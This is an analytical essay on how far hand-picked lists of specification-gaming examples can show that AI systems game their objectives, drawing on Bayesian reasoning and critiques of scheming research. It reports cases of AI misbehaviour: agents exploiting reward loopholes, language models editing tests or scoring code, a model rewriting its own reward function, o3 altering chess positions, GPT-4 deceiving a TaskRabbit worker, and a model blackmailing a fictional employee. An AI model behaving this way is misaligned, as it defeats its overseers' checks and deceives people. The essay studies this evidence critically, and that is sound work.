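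Krakovna also left out cases that do fit. In one, an evolutionary algorithm designed a lens system that met every formal requirement but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. In another, the experimenters limited the processor time a repaired program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none. A third is Schoenauer's piles of rocks. A collector trying to make the problem look as large as possible could have added all three in half an hour, so their absence looks more like the result of a project that took ten hours in total.

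The definition still left room for judgement, and some borderline cases got in. Researchers disabled a robot's gripper to see how it would move a small box without grasping it. The robot hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open, then carried the box around. Lehman and colleagues classify this as exploiting a flaw in the hardware, but also say it exceeded the experimenters' expectations. The aim was to move the box to as many places as possible, and the robot did that. Another entry describes a simulated runner that hopped and dived to increase its reward, which sounds as much like a clumsy solution as a clear hack. A stricter collector might have left out both. The 2024 copy does not record the submissions Krakovna rejected, so there is no way to tell whether borderline cases were usually included.

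Other collectors concerned with AI safety, including AI Impacts, used looser rules and kept some of the welcome surprises. Armstrong's summary of the paper includes both the robot that walked on its elbows and the parasites in Tierra, but its title is *The many ways AIs behave badly*. A LessWrong thread called *Reward hacking and Goodhart’s law by evolutionary algorithms* includes a long quotation about Hodjat's compact solution, which turned out to be correct in every case. Hodjat's system is not an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

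These looser collections distort the picture differently from the master list. Krakovna omitted the welcome surprises, which does not mislead a reader who knows that the list covers only gaming. Armstrong and the forum thread included some of them under headings that present good solutions as misconduct. This is harder for a reader to correct because a robot that succeeded is listed as a failure.

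### Whether the bias was there already

The neutral sources already had the bias that safety researchers are said to have brought back. Experimenters noticed the exploits that produced startling scores, told their colleagues the funny ones, and sent the best of those to three editors, who published about a third of them. All of these steps favored surprising stories, and for the digital evolution stories they were finished before Krakovna opened the spreadsheet. Her check was one of the few steps at which a surprising story could be rejected.

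Krakovna did restrict the list by subject. At least half of the stories in Lehman and colleagues' collection describe things going well or resembling biology, but none of the 14 entries drawn from it do. The list therefore only partly reintroduces the bias. The neutral researchers already preferred striking stories, while the concentration on failures came from a definition that Krakovna stated openly.

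## What examples chosen by someone else can and cannot prove

Experimenters and collectors picked the entries on the master list because they were striking failures. A reader could therefore draw false conclusions from the list even if every entry were true. Ignoring the list would also be a mistake, because some conclusions need only a few true cases, however they were picked. Probability theory gives a fairly exact way to tell which conclusions those are.

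### How selection changes what a true report is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift someone's belief between two hypotheses. Work out how probable the evidence would be if the first hypothesis were true, and divide that by how probable it would be if the second were true. The result is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds:

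new odds = old odds × P(evidence | first hypothesis) / P(evidence | second hypothesis).

Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind, however vivid it is.

The evidence in a report includes how the reporter chose what to mention, so the same words can support opposite conclusions. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. A follow-up essay, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, works through the arithmetic. If the reporter would have described those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. The odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if the reporter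 mentions every head and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails. Each tail halves the odds, which end up at 1 to 16, a probability of 6%.

A collector of examples is more like someone who wants to mention three heads and does so whenever there are at least three. Ten flips produce at least three heads 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads and 70% of the time if it favours tails, so hearing about three heads raises the probability that the coin favours heads only from 50% to 59%. With a thousand flips, either coin would almost certainly produce three heads, so hearing about them would leave the probability at about 50%.

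Yudkowsky finds the same structure in the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides money, and the host opens another door to reveal an empty room. If the host always does this, the contestant should switch to the remaining door. If the host does it only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching loses. The contestant sees the same empty room either way, so the right choice depends on the host's habits.

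This reasoning is easy to abuse, and Yudkowsky warns against using it to dismiss every unwelcome argument as filtered. People who already know the best evidence for their own side have no reason to suppose that more of it is hidden, so the facts on the other side still count against their view.

Economists have studied this problem with a seller in place of the reporter. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misreport them. If the buyer can detect whenever facts are withheld, the buyer should assume that those facts are very unfavourable. Withholding them then hurts the salesman at least as much as disclosing them would, so he discloses everything that matters.

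Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of *N* facts. The salesman shows the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. A reader who applied this reasoning to Krakovna's list would assume that no unlisted case is more alarming than the mildest entry. That would be too severe, because Krakovna left out the robots that evolved to deceive each other, which someone choosing the most alarming cases would have kept. Milgrom's buyer also knows *N*, but no reader of the master list knows how many training runs its examples were drawn from.

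Milgrom suggests studying an unknown *N* but doesn't work out that case. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* covers a related case, in which a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive. The buyer can't tell whether a silent seller has a bad result or no result, so silence no longer counts fully against the product.

Unlike Milgrom's salesman, most collectors also want to inform people. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, model a sender who has many true anecdotes but can pass on only one, and who wants both to inform the listener accurately and to nudge them in some direction. Even a slight wish to nudge leads the sender to choose an extreme anecdote, although a nearly typical one is almost certainly available. A listener who knows what the sender wants can correct for this and be right on average, but still learns less because extreme anecdotes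 are a less precise guide to the truth.

When extreme anecdotes are common enough, a listener may do better hearing from a like-minded sender who knows only one or two anecdotes than from an expert who knows thousands. By the same reasoning, a sceptic could sensibly prefer an ordinary engineer's account of last week's training runs to sixty of the best stories from three decades.

The temptation disappears if the sender can commit in advance to a rule for choosing, because the best rule is then to send the most informative anecdote, which is usually a typical one. Krakovna published a rule, which was to include clear hacks and leave out merely poor solutions. That rule doesn't produce typical cases, but readers who know it can allow for it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018) finds that selection the reader expects can even make evidence more accurate, depending on how the data are distributed.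 *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind" because the serious errors come when readers are wrong about how someone chose the evidence.

### What the length of the list shows

For the master list, the counterpart of the number of coin flips is the number of training runs that could have produced an entry. A simple model gives the expected length of such a list:

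expected entries = *N* × *r* × *s*,

where *N* is the number of training runs, *r* is the share of runs that show specification gaming, and *s* is the chance that people notice such a case and put it on the list. Suppose that *N* is a million and the list has 60 entries. Each row of this table then fits the list exactly:

| Share of runs with gaming (*r*) | Runs with gaming | Chance that a case reaches the list (*s*) |
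|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.06% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 60% |

A list of 60 entries is about equally probable in every row, so the likelihood ratio between any two rows is about 1. Someone who considered 10% and 0.01% equally plausible before counting the entries should still do so afterward.

Only outside information about *s* could show which row is right. So many cases drop out before they reach a list that *s* is probably closer to 0.06% than to 60%, which would make gaming fairly common if *N* were a million. On this model, critics who stress how much the collectors filtered out are therefore giving a reason to think that gaming happens more often than the list's length suggests. But *N* is also a guess, and with a billion runs, *r* would be a thousand times lower in every row.

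The list does set a lower bound on *r*. Since *s* can't exceed 1, at least 60 of the million runs must have involved gaming, so *r* is at least 0.006%. A larger *N* lowers this bound but never to zero, because one true case is enough to refute the claim that gaming never happens. Readers can accept that at least one case is true without trusting the entries much. The 2024 copy has 62 entries, or 57 without the five weakest. If each of those 57 had a 90% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were wrong would be about 0.25%.

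People are bad at allowing for an unknown *N*, the size of the group that examples are drawn from. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) opens with a string of news stories about cardiologists who committed fraud, sexual assault and worse, which make the whole profession look sinister. The author then admits picking cardiologists more or less at random. A determined writer could do the same to any large group. The author also asks readers to judge police brutality from the number of stories they have heard, and then asks whether the United States has 100,000 police officers or ten times as many. Readers who don't know can't tell from those stories whether the problem is widespread or limited.

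The model leaves out two things. First, many runs of the same experiment may find the same loophole in a reward, but the list has one entry for all of them. Second, some kinds of gaming are more likely to reach the list than others. If somersaulting creatures were 1,000 times as likely to be listed as slightly inflated scores, equal numbers of each on the list would mean that inflated scores were 1,000 times as common as somersaulting creatures in the laboratory.

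### Six conclusions people draw from the lists

The conclusions that people draw from lists of gaming cases need different kinds of evidence:

| Conclusion | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| Gaming happens | One true case |
| It takes many forms | True cases that differ in kind |
| Designers fail to foresee it | Cases that surprised the designer and, to show how often, a count of the loopholes that designers caught in time |
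| It is common | A count of gaming runs and a count of all runs |
| It worsens with capability | Weaker and stronger systems on the same tasks |
| It threatens humanity | Evidence about how severe gaming by very capable systems would be |

A hand-picked list is as good as a random sample for showing that specification gaming happens, because selecting a true case doesn't make it false.

The list also gives good evidence that gaming takes many forms. A collector's taste for novelty helps here, because a random sample of gaming runs might mostly repeat the same few exploits. The number of entries somewhat overstates the number of forms, since some entries are alike. Sims's towers and Krcah's pole-vaulters both exploited the fact that tall things fall a long way, and Vamplew's robot and the Roomba both drove backwards because nothing penalised it. But few people would consider an overflowing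 braking force and a vibrating soccer robot the same form of gaming.

Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the list demonstrates "the magnitude of the problem and the sheer number of ways" an agent can game an objective. They were right about the number of ways, but the magnitude of the problem depends on how often gaming happens and how much harm it does, and a count of examples can't show either.

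Most entries involve a designer who didn't foresee the loophole, so the list proves that competent people miss loopholes but can't show how often. When a designer spots a loophole in advance and closes it, there is no failure to report, so sixty reported failures are compatible with a hundred such successes or a hundred thousand.

The claim that gaming is common has the weakest support relative to how often people make it. Krakovna and colleagues call these behaviours "common" in the same sentence that mentions their collection of around 60 examples, which encourages readers to treat the number as support for the claim, though it provides none. Experience training agents for a living may be better evidence than any list, but Irpan had that experience too and thought reward hacking was the exception. Only experiments that count all the runs can show how common gaming is, and researchers have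 since done some.

Reading more of the entries doesn't help show how often gaming happens either. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, an essay on Gwern's website, describes a similar paradox about news, in which a heavy reader collects more and more true stories that are increasingly unrepresentative of the world. Someone who goes from ten gaming stories to sixty will probably feel better informed about how often gaming happens, but won't be. Academic journals can create the same problem. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, a review of selective publication in economics, lists how surprising a finding is among the possible reasons for selecting it, and this selection biases the resulting estimates.

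The dates on the list can't establish that gaming worsens with capability, because that requires comparing weaker systems with stronger ones. The list roughly doubled between 2018 and 2020, but researchers were also training many more agents than in earlier decades, and the submission form made it easier for a case to reach the list. With *N* and *s* both rising, the number of entries could grow while *r* stayed flat or fell. For the same reason, the near-absence of entries after 2019 doesn't mean that gaming declined.

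*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) relies on better evidence for this conclusion. Pan and colleagues (2022) gave agents misspecified goals and found that the more capable agents strayed further from what the designers intended, sometimes suddenly. Because they compared agents of different ability, selecting striking examples couldn't have produced the trend, though their choice of tasks might have influenced it. Hadshar treats such evidence as tentative.

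Krakovna and colleagues also argue that we should expect the trend because a very good algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. This argument is based on how optimisation works, so its strength doesn't depend on any list of examples.

The lists give the least support to the claim that gaming threatens humanity. Hadshar's review for AI Impacts found strong evidence that AI systems game their specifications to some degree, but no catastrophic cases. For gaming to cause large-scale harm, a wrong goal would have to look right for long enough that people used the system where the stakes were high, and then diverge extremely from what they wanted. A falling tower is so obviously wrong that nobody would use it where the stakes were high.

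A healthcare screening system deployed in 2019 comes closer to this pattern. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of patients' care, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less, and the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The system looked good enough to deploy and then did real harm, though far short of a catastrophe.

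Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk, but no sceptics. Several of the six said that examples from existing systems were only a small part of their reasons for worrying about power-seeking AI. One gave examples a weight of 40% and theoretical arguments 60%, but admitted to more or less making the numbers up. Most of these researchers' case therefore lies outside the master list, and discrediting the whole list would not affect that part.

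### The argument from fifty loopholes

Krakovna has a reason to collect many cases even if none of them is typical. In a review of the project written when the list had 50 entries, Krakovna observed that people who hear a single example often reply that the designer could simply close that loophole. Fifty examples make it easier to see that this approach doesn't scale, and they seem much less obvious in hindsight than a single loophole can.

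The variety of the examples is a good argument against the idea that a single patch would be enough. Sims's fix for the falling creatures would not stop a program from deleting its own answer files. The argument depends only on the examples being different from one another, which is still true when a collector has selected them.

The claim about scale depends on how many loopholes a single task has. The loopholes on the master list come from nearly as many different tasks, and fifty designers with one loophole each to close have a manageable job. Patching becomes hopeless when one task has many loopholes. Suppose a task has *m* loopholes and the designer foresees each with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of foreseeing them all is *q*^*m*. If *q* is 90%, the designer has a 35% chance of foreseeing all the loopholes in a task with ten and a 0.5% chance in a task with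 fifty. The master list usually gives one loophole per task, so it doesn't show how large *m* is.

Tasks where more than one fix failed are better evidence. Ofria's organisms got past two versions of the test, and Punch's algorithm got past a patched energy model. These cases show that *m* is sometimes greater than one, though people remember them partly because a second failure makes a better story. Most entries leave out whether the designer's first fix worked, so they don't help here.

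Readers can test the claim about hindsight on themselves by covering up the outcome of each entry, reading the task and the reward, and guessing what the system did. Those who keep guessing wrong learn something about the limits of foresight. But the test is harder than ordinary design work because the collectors preferred exploits that had already surprised somebody.

### Why missing worse cases are informative

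When someone makes a weak case but would have made a strong one if they could, that suggests no strong case was available. In the discussion under the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's belief should rise with each good point a clever advocate makes and fall sharply when the advocate stops, because the listener then knows that no more points are coming. A commenter called g added that the listener should compare the points with what such an advocate would have offered if the evidence were evenly balanced.

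*Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a page of notes by Gwern, includes a numerical example from an online discussion. Arguments for some claim have an average strength of 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. An advocate who has ten arguments presents the best four, with strengths from 1.07 to 1.10. On their own, these four favour the claim by more than 2 to 1. But the six that the advocate held back must all be weaker than 1.07, which is less likely if the claim is true. Taking them into account shifts the odds to 5 to 2 against the claim. If the advocate had only six arguments and held back two, the odds would be about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the claim.

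Collectors who worried about AI had good reason to list any agent that did serious damage. Until 2020, their lists mostly contained creatures falling over, boats going in circles and Lego blocks upside down. If spectacular disasters are absent from a list, the *N* × *r* × *s* model gives a rough upper limit on how often they happened. Suppose that half of all such disasters would have reached the list, and that *N* is again a million. If they happened in more than 0.0006% of runs, the list would have at least a 95% chance of including one. For inconspicuous cheats with a 0.06% chance of reaching the list, finding none would only suggest a rate below 0.5%.

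The ceiling applies only to disasters that people would recognise. The experimenters were delighted with Schoenauer's piles of rocks until an expert looked at them. Similarly, an agent that did harm while appearing to do good work could stay off the list because nobody noticed the harm.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reason similarly about their own sample in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They graded 19 studies of properties that could lead to humans losing control of AI, including reward hacking, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. They had picked the studies partly for their influence on AI safety debates, which probably favoured striking results. They point out that this bias strengthens their cautious verdict, since even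 a sample tilted towards alarming findings gave only weak support. Their reasoning holds for the systems in those studies, all released by mid-2025, and they say it doesn't limit what more capable ones might do.

In a review of the list, Krakovna noted that some agents had exploited bugs in how a game calculated their reward, but that there was no real example of an agent gaining control of the reward channel, the mechanism that delivers the reward. Krakovna thought this was probably because the agents of the time had too few possible actions. Krakovna would have been glad to list such a case, so the statement that there was none was credible. In April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues still had to illustrate the danger with imaginary systems, such as a traffic optimiser that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach.

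That gap has since closed. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, reported that language models had often raised their test scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, on tasks that METR had tried to make robust to cheating. A test score isn't necessarily the reward that a model trains on, but an earlier experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), which Uuk and colleagues assess, involved the reward itself. After training on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, models rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to do so. This was rare and the setting was artificial, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate the behaviour.

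Krakovna's explanation for the gap has held up well. A simulated robot can push a block but can't reach the file that holds its score. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that agents which can write and run code have many new ways to find unintended solutions to a test. The lack of reward-tampering cases was good evidence about the agents of 2020, most of which couldn't tamper with their reward, but poor evidence about later systems that could.

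## Whether the collectors' motives distort the choice

A list can mislead even if its compiler has no cause to promote. But many people who complain that insiders chose the examples presumably suspect something worse, that safety researchers picked whatever would frighten readers. Set out as an argument, the charge is:

1. The collectors wanted to persuade people that AI is dangerous.
2. That wish shaped which cases they chose.
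3. Choosing cases in this way cancels the value of having neutral sources.

Motivated selection occurs when a wish to support a conclusion determines what someone picks. A collector who wants to persuade isn't necessarily doing this, since they may choose the same cases as someone with no stake in the conclusion.

### What Krakovna wanted the list for

Krakovna has been open about using the master list to argue that safety problems are hard and need general solutions. Looking back at the project when it had 50 entries, Krakovna counted it among "safety outreach tools" and concluded that such tools have more impact if they are fun and easy to engage with.

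One reader told Krakovna how the list had helped in conversations about AI risk. Before it existed, the reader often had to think up an example on the spot, confident that it was representative but unsure that it had ever happened. The list supplied real cases, with sources the other person could look up, but it couldn't show that those cases were representative.

Krakovna also used the examples in research to distinguish two problems. In reward gaming, the designer chose the wrong reward formula, as with the score in the boat race. In reward tampering, the formula is implemented badly or sits in the environment where the agent can affect it. Krakovna's example of tampering is an agent that found a bug in the Atari game *Q\*bert*, which made the platforms blink and gave the agent a huge number of points. Telling the two problems apart requires knowing exactly what went wrong in each case,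 so exaggerating the cases would have undermined Krakovna's own work.

Krakovna made these remarks after the list had become unexpectedly popular. The April 2018 announcement offered it as a resource for AI safety research and discussion. The remarks are therefore better evidence of what the list turned out to be good for than of Krakovna's motives when choosing the first 30 entries. Still, Krakovna used the list for outreach while continuing to choose its entries. The first premise is true of Krakovna in a mild form, since "safety problems are hard" is a more modest message than "AI is dangerous". It is not true of Lehman and colleagues, who mainly wanted to impress biologists.

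### Signs of motivated choice

Dropping false stories and including details that weaken a case doesn't prove much about a collector's motives. A collector who cared only about persuading readers might keep a good story after learning that it was false, and leave out any detail that weakened a case. But a shrewd advocate would also drop false stories, because readers who caught one would stop trusting the rest.

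The tank legend is the best test available, because Gwern wanted it to be true and spent more than five years looking for its source. In the closest real research, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall trained a simple network in the early 1960s to find tanks in aerial photographs. They reported no failure in their 1964 paper. Gwern doubts their method could have learned to rely on overall brightness, because it first reduced each photograph to something like an outline.

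Gwern rejected the idea of keeping the tank story as a "noble lie", partly because fiction already had too much influence on discussions of AI risk. This is only weak evidence against motivated selection, because dropping the story also suited Gwern's wider argument. The story is about badly chosen training data. Gwern thought this was a lesser problem than a wrong reward, which more data can't fix and which does more damage as the algorithm improves. The essay's list of real reward failures comes directly after that argument. Dropping the story therefore removed one example of a problem Gwern considered overrated and left more room for examples of reward failures.

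Gwern also objected that the story encourages complacency, because it suggests that AI systems are toys whose failures are obvious and sometimes funny. The same objection applies to the lists. Most entries on the master list are obvious, funny failures, such as somersaulting towers and backward-driving robots, so the list would be an odd way to frighten people if that had been Krakovna's main aim.

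The skin lesion entry disappeared from the master list, which is also some evidence against a bias toward alarming examples. An alarmist would want to keep a classifier that judges cancer by the presence of a ruler. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) called the falling creatures amusing but introduced the mushroom and skin lesion classifiers as more worrying.

Krakovna may have removed it as the wrong kind of failure. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation, in which the designers reward the right thing but the system learns an undesired goal and pursues it competently in new situations. The header of the 2024 copy links to a separate collection of goal misgeneralisation cases. But both classifiers learned from correct labels, so Krakovna would have had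 the same reason to remove the mushroom entry.

Gwern raises a doubt about the skin lesion case that would explain the different treatment. Dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the photograph is evidence that the lesion may be malignant. As long as they keep measuring, a classifier that relies on rulers might do no worse in practice. The order of the mushroom pictures, by contrast, is no guide to any mushroom outside the experiment. Gwern also notes that the problem with rulers appeared in press coverage and not in the research paper. Both are good reasons to remove the entry, though it is only a guess that Krakovna acted on either.

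*Specification Gaming Examples* notes that the reappearing key in *Montezuma's Revenge* may be an intended feature. This is candid, since most readers would never have found out. But if the key is a feature, the case isn't gaming, and a stricter collector would have removed the entry or settled the question.

The best evidence for motivated selection is probably the entry on *Elite Dangerous*, which has a Skynet headline and states no objective. Armstrong found it, and Krakovna kept it. But Krakovna was equally lenient towards the tweet about the Roomba and the simulated runner that hopped. Having only ten hours for the whole project would explain all three decisions, while a wish to alarm people would explain only the one about *Elite Dangerous*. Most of the doubtful entries that stayed on the list are comic, and the only one known to have been deleted was about cancer. These are few cases,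 but they suggest that if outreach distorted the choice at all, it favoured entertaining examples, which the neutral experimenters also preferred.

One can also check how much the finders' motives mattered by deleting entries according to who found them. Removing the entries that credit safety researchers or Gwern, and those that name no finder, leaves 32 of the 62. Removing four more that came from anonymous submissions, and a few from other people who worked on AI safety, such as Vamplew, leaves about 25. The shorter list would leave a reader with much the same impression, since it still has the falling creatures, the flipped Lego block, the program that deleted its answer files and the digital organisms that stopped copying during tests.

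One kind of case does disappear completely, the kind in which an agent fools a learned model that is judging its behaviour. The six entries of this kind are the Pong player, the robot hand, three other Atari agents, and a robot arm that got an image classifier to register that it had pushed an object onto a marker when it hadn't. The list credits Leike with all of these except the robot hand, and he was working on using learned models to judge agents' behaviour. So the finders' interests did influence the list, because they added cases from their own research. Their familiarity with such cases explains this at least as well as a wish to persuade.

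The check shows that the finders' motives made little difference to the overall impression. It doesn't show whether Krakovna's motives did, because Krakovna approved the remaining 25 entries too.

### When a belief's origin counts against it

Even if the collectors chose cases to persuade, anyone who concluded that the neutral sources are now worthless would be relying on genealogical debunking, an argument against a belief based on where it came from or why people hold it. Philosophers disagree about when this is legitimate, but they have made some useful distinctions.

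In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because one remembers that its name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief, but it is also grounds for the belief, meaning a reason to think it true. Many causes of a belief aren't grounds. Someone may believe that AI systems game their objectives partly because a friend posted an amusing spreadsheet, and partly because Sims's creatures fell over when he rewarded speed. The collector's motive helps explain why the spreadsheet exists and why it is amusing. A critic who discusses only that motive hasn't yet addressed what the creatures did, which is grounds for the belief.

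Causes can matter, however, and Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out what a critic has to show. The general form has two premises:

- **Causal premise:** some process explains why a person believes something.
- **Epistemic premise:** that process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't follow the truth.

If both hold, the person's belief is unjustified. A coin flip is off track, and so is a doting mother's admiration for her son, since she would admire whatever he did. Once people learn that they hold a belief only for such a reason, they should give it up. Kahane stresses that the belief may still be true, since the son may really be admirable.

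The causal premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because an off-track cause discredits a belief only if nothing that tracks the truth also led to it. If Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have studied physics or come to believe in relativity, but nobody thinks this counts against the theory. Kahane also discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, the disease might only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe.

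The collectors' motives seem only to have drawn their attention to these cases, as a disease might have drawn Marx's attention to alienation. Worry about AI led people to search old papers for specification gaming, and the papers already contained examples. Readers who believe that Sims's creatures fell over believe it because Sims reported it, and they can check his paper. The collectors' worry explains why readers heard this story in 2018 rather than another, but the story can still be true.

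The doting mother suggests a more exact test. Her admiration is worthless as evidence because she would feel it even if her son behaved badly. So would the collectors have produced the same list if the conclusion they favoured had been false? The answer depends on the conclusion:

- **Gaming happens.** If it never did, Sims, Ofria and Punch would have had nothing to report. The collectors would have been left with legends and misunderstandings, and the history of the tank story shows that at least one of them was prepared to reject a legend. The list would have looked very different.
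- **Gaming is common.** The list would have looked much the same if it were rare, since its length is compatible with almost any rate.
- **Gaming will one day threaten humanity.** If it never will, the creatures would have fallen over in 1994 all the same, and Krakovna would have had the same reasons to include them.

The way the list was produced makes it a poor guide to how common or how dangerous gaming is, but the collectors' motives aren't to blame. An indifferent collector using the same definition would have produced a similar list, just as uninformative about both questions. The objection to the collectors' motives therefore matters only if their list differs from the indifferent collector's in a way that affects the conclusion.

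Such a difference is most likely to appear in borderline cases. Kahane observes that the origin of a belief matters most when people have no further reasons to give and must rely on intuition. Deciding whether a hopping runner is a clear hack or just a clumsy solution requires a judgement about what its designers would have accepted, and people who already expect AI to cheat may be quicker to call it a hack. Whether a program deleted its answer files is a question of fact, so readers who distrust the collectors have reason to discount entries like the runner but not that one.

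Motives also matter when people rely on the collectors' opinions instead of their examples. Kahane mentions a case from the philosopher Tim Mulgan. Most philosophers think that the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any pleasant experiences they like, refutes the view that only pleasure is good. Many undergraduates are unconvinced, but few of them become philosophers, so the agreement among philosophers is less impressive than it seems. Similarly, people who see nothing ominous in a flipped Lego block are unlikely to take up AI safety, so agreement among safety researchers that gaming is ominous is weak evidence that it is, although who joins the field has no effect on whether the block flipped.

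### The comparison with ape-language research

The most thorough critique of motives in this area is about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. All twelve worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. They consider these risks serious, and object that poor evidence makes them harder to assess.

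Ape language research seemed very successful at first. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their own child and taught her 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Francine Patterson called herself the mother of a gorilla named Koko, and her collaborators regularly accused her of picking the best anecdotes for the media.

Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was just as hopeful. He named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky and imagined taking him to Africa as an interpreter. But he recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. The trainers turned out to be unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest utterance, 16 signs in which he repeatedly asked for an orange, had no grammar. Once Terrace published these results, the funding disappeared.

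Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming. Most AI safety researchers are worried, so they may over-interpret behaviour that seems to confirm their fears. A small, overlapping set of authors from a "tight-knit community" writes most of the papers, which encourages groupthink. Many of the papers report statistics, but the discussion often focuses on cherry-picked examples.

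One such example comes from OpenAI's report on its model GPT-4. In the popular version, the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and also did the web browsing, which the model couldn't do. In another experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had written the scenario so that the model had no other way to reach its goal.

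They treat specification gaming quite differently. When they explain why scheming is plausible in theory, they cite a "large literature" on gaming and related problems as already known. Their reference for gaming is the 2020 post by Krakovna and colleagues, which draws on the same hand-picked examples. The citation adds no new evidence that gaming happens, but it shows that people who are very wary of anecdotes, and of the community that collects them, still accept that it does.

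It makes sense to separate scheming from specification gaming. Saying that a system schemes is a claim about its goals and what it is hiding, so a hopeful or fearful observer can read a lot into its behaviour. Identifying gaming needs no such interpretation. Sims wanted to see walking, but the simulator measured the speed, whereas the Gardners wanted to see signs and had to decide what counted as one. Terrace's own explanation of Nim, which replaced the more exciting idea that the chimpanzee had learned language, is a kind of gaming. Nim had learned that producing lots of signs brought food or tickles sooner, which Summerfield and colleagues remark is very similar to reward hacking.

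Unlike cases such as Ofria's, the blackmail experiment also gives no assurance that the behavior wasn't staged, because its designers built a situation to see whether a model would misbehave.

The complaint about missing baselines, however, applies fully to the lists. Nobody worked out how often Washoe would produce an apt pair of signs by chance. An animal that makes enough combinations will eventually sign "water" and "bird" near a swan. Similarly, the master list includes striking results but not the ordinary runs that surrounded them.

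Some of the criticisms made by Summerfield and colleagues also apply to more recent work on gaming. In one study, researchers had language models play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to see whether they would cheat. Summerfield's group accepts the result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the pieces' positions in 74% of its games. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 8%. But the researchers' definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the theory that a model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and some of those moves could simply have been bad. Such a definition lets researchers' expectations affect the results even when they count every game.

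Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate the objection that anecdotes are good enough for people who are worried about the worst case. They reply with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. A single bad call doesn't reveal whether the player is cheating or made a mistake, so observers need to see whether it keeps happening. This reply is stronger for scheming than for specification gaming. Training and evolution both repeat what scores well, so a behaviour that takes over a population of simulated creatures has already happened many times. This argument is weaker for cases like the Roomba, where nobody knows how often the robot reversed.

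Another objection is that scheming would be so dangerous that researchers should accept weaker evidence for it. The reply is that judging the strength of evidence by the stakes leads to groupthink and confirmation bias. That seems right about belief, but researchers can still take precautions against scheming without believing it will happen, just as people buy fire insurance without believing their house will burn down.

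They concede that the analogy with chimpanzees fails in one respect. AI systems improve much faster than the chimpanzees' language did, so a result could be useless by the time researchers had run every possible control experiment. They think researchers have gone too far in favouring speed, but accept that publishing early is sometimes right.

### The critics' motives

The same test applies to people who accuse the collectors of bias. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) uses "debunking" for the common habit of rejecting what people report by attributing biases to them, and asks how often this can justify keeping one's own opinion when others disagree. The habit is tempting because almost everyone has some motive. Kahane warns that both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking.

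Summerfield and colleagues also have a cause, which is to make the field more rigorous, and they also chose their examples. They write that studies of scheming "often" lack control conditions but don't count how many do, so an unfriendly reader could accuse them of cherry-picking the worst papers. But they say that their criticisms don't apply to every paper, and they praise several, including an Anthropic experiment whose control condition they hold up as a model. This is mildly reassuring, like the note on the *Montezuma's Revenge* entry. Their motives have no bearing on whether a researcher suggested TaskRabbit, and their examples couldn't establish how often studies lack controls even if they had no cause to promote.

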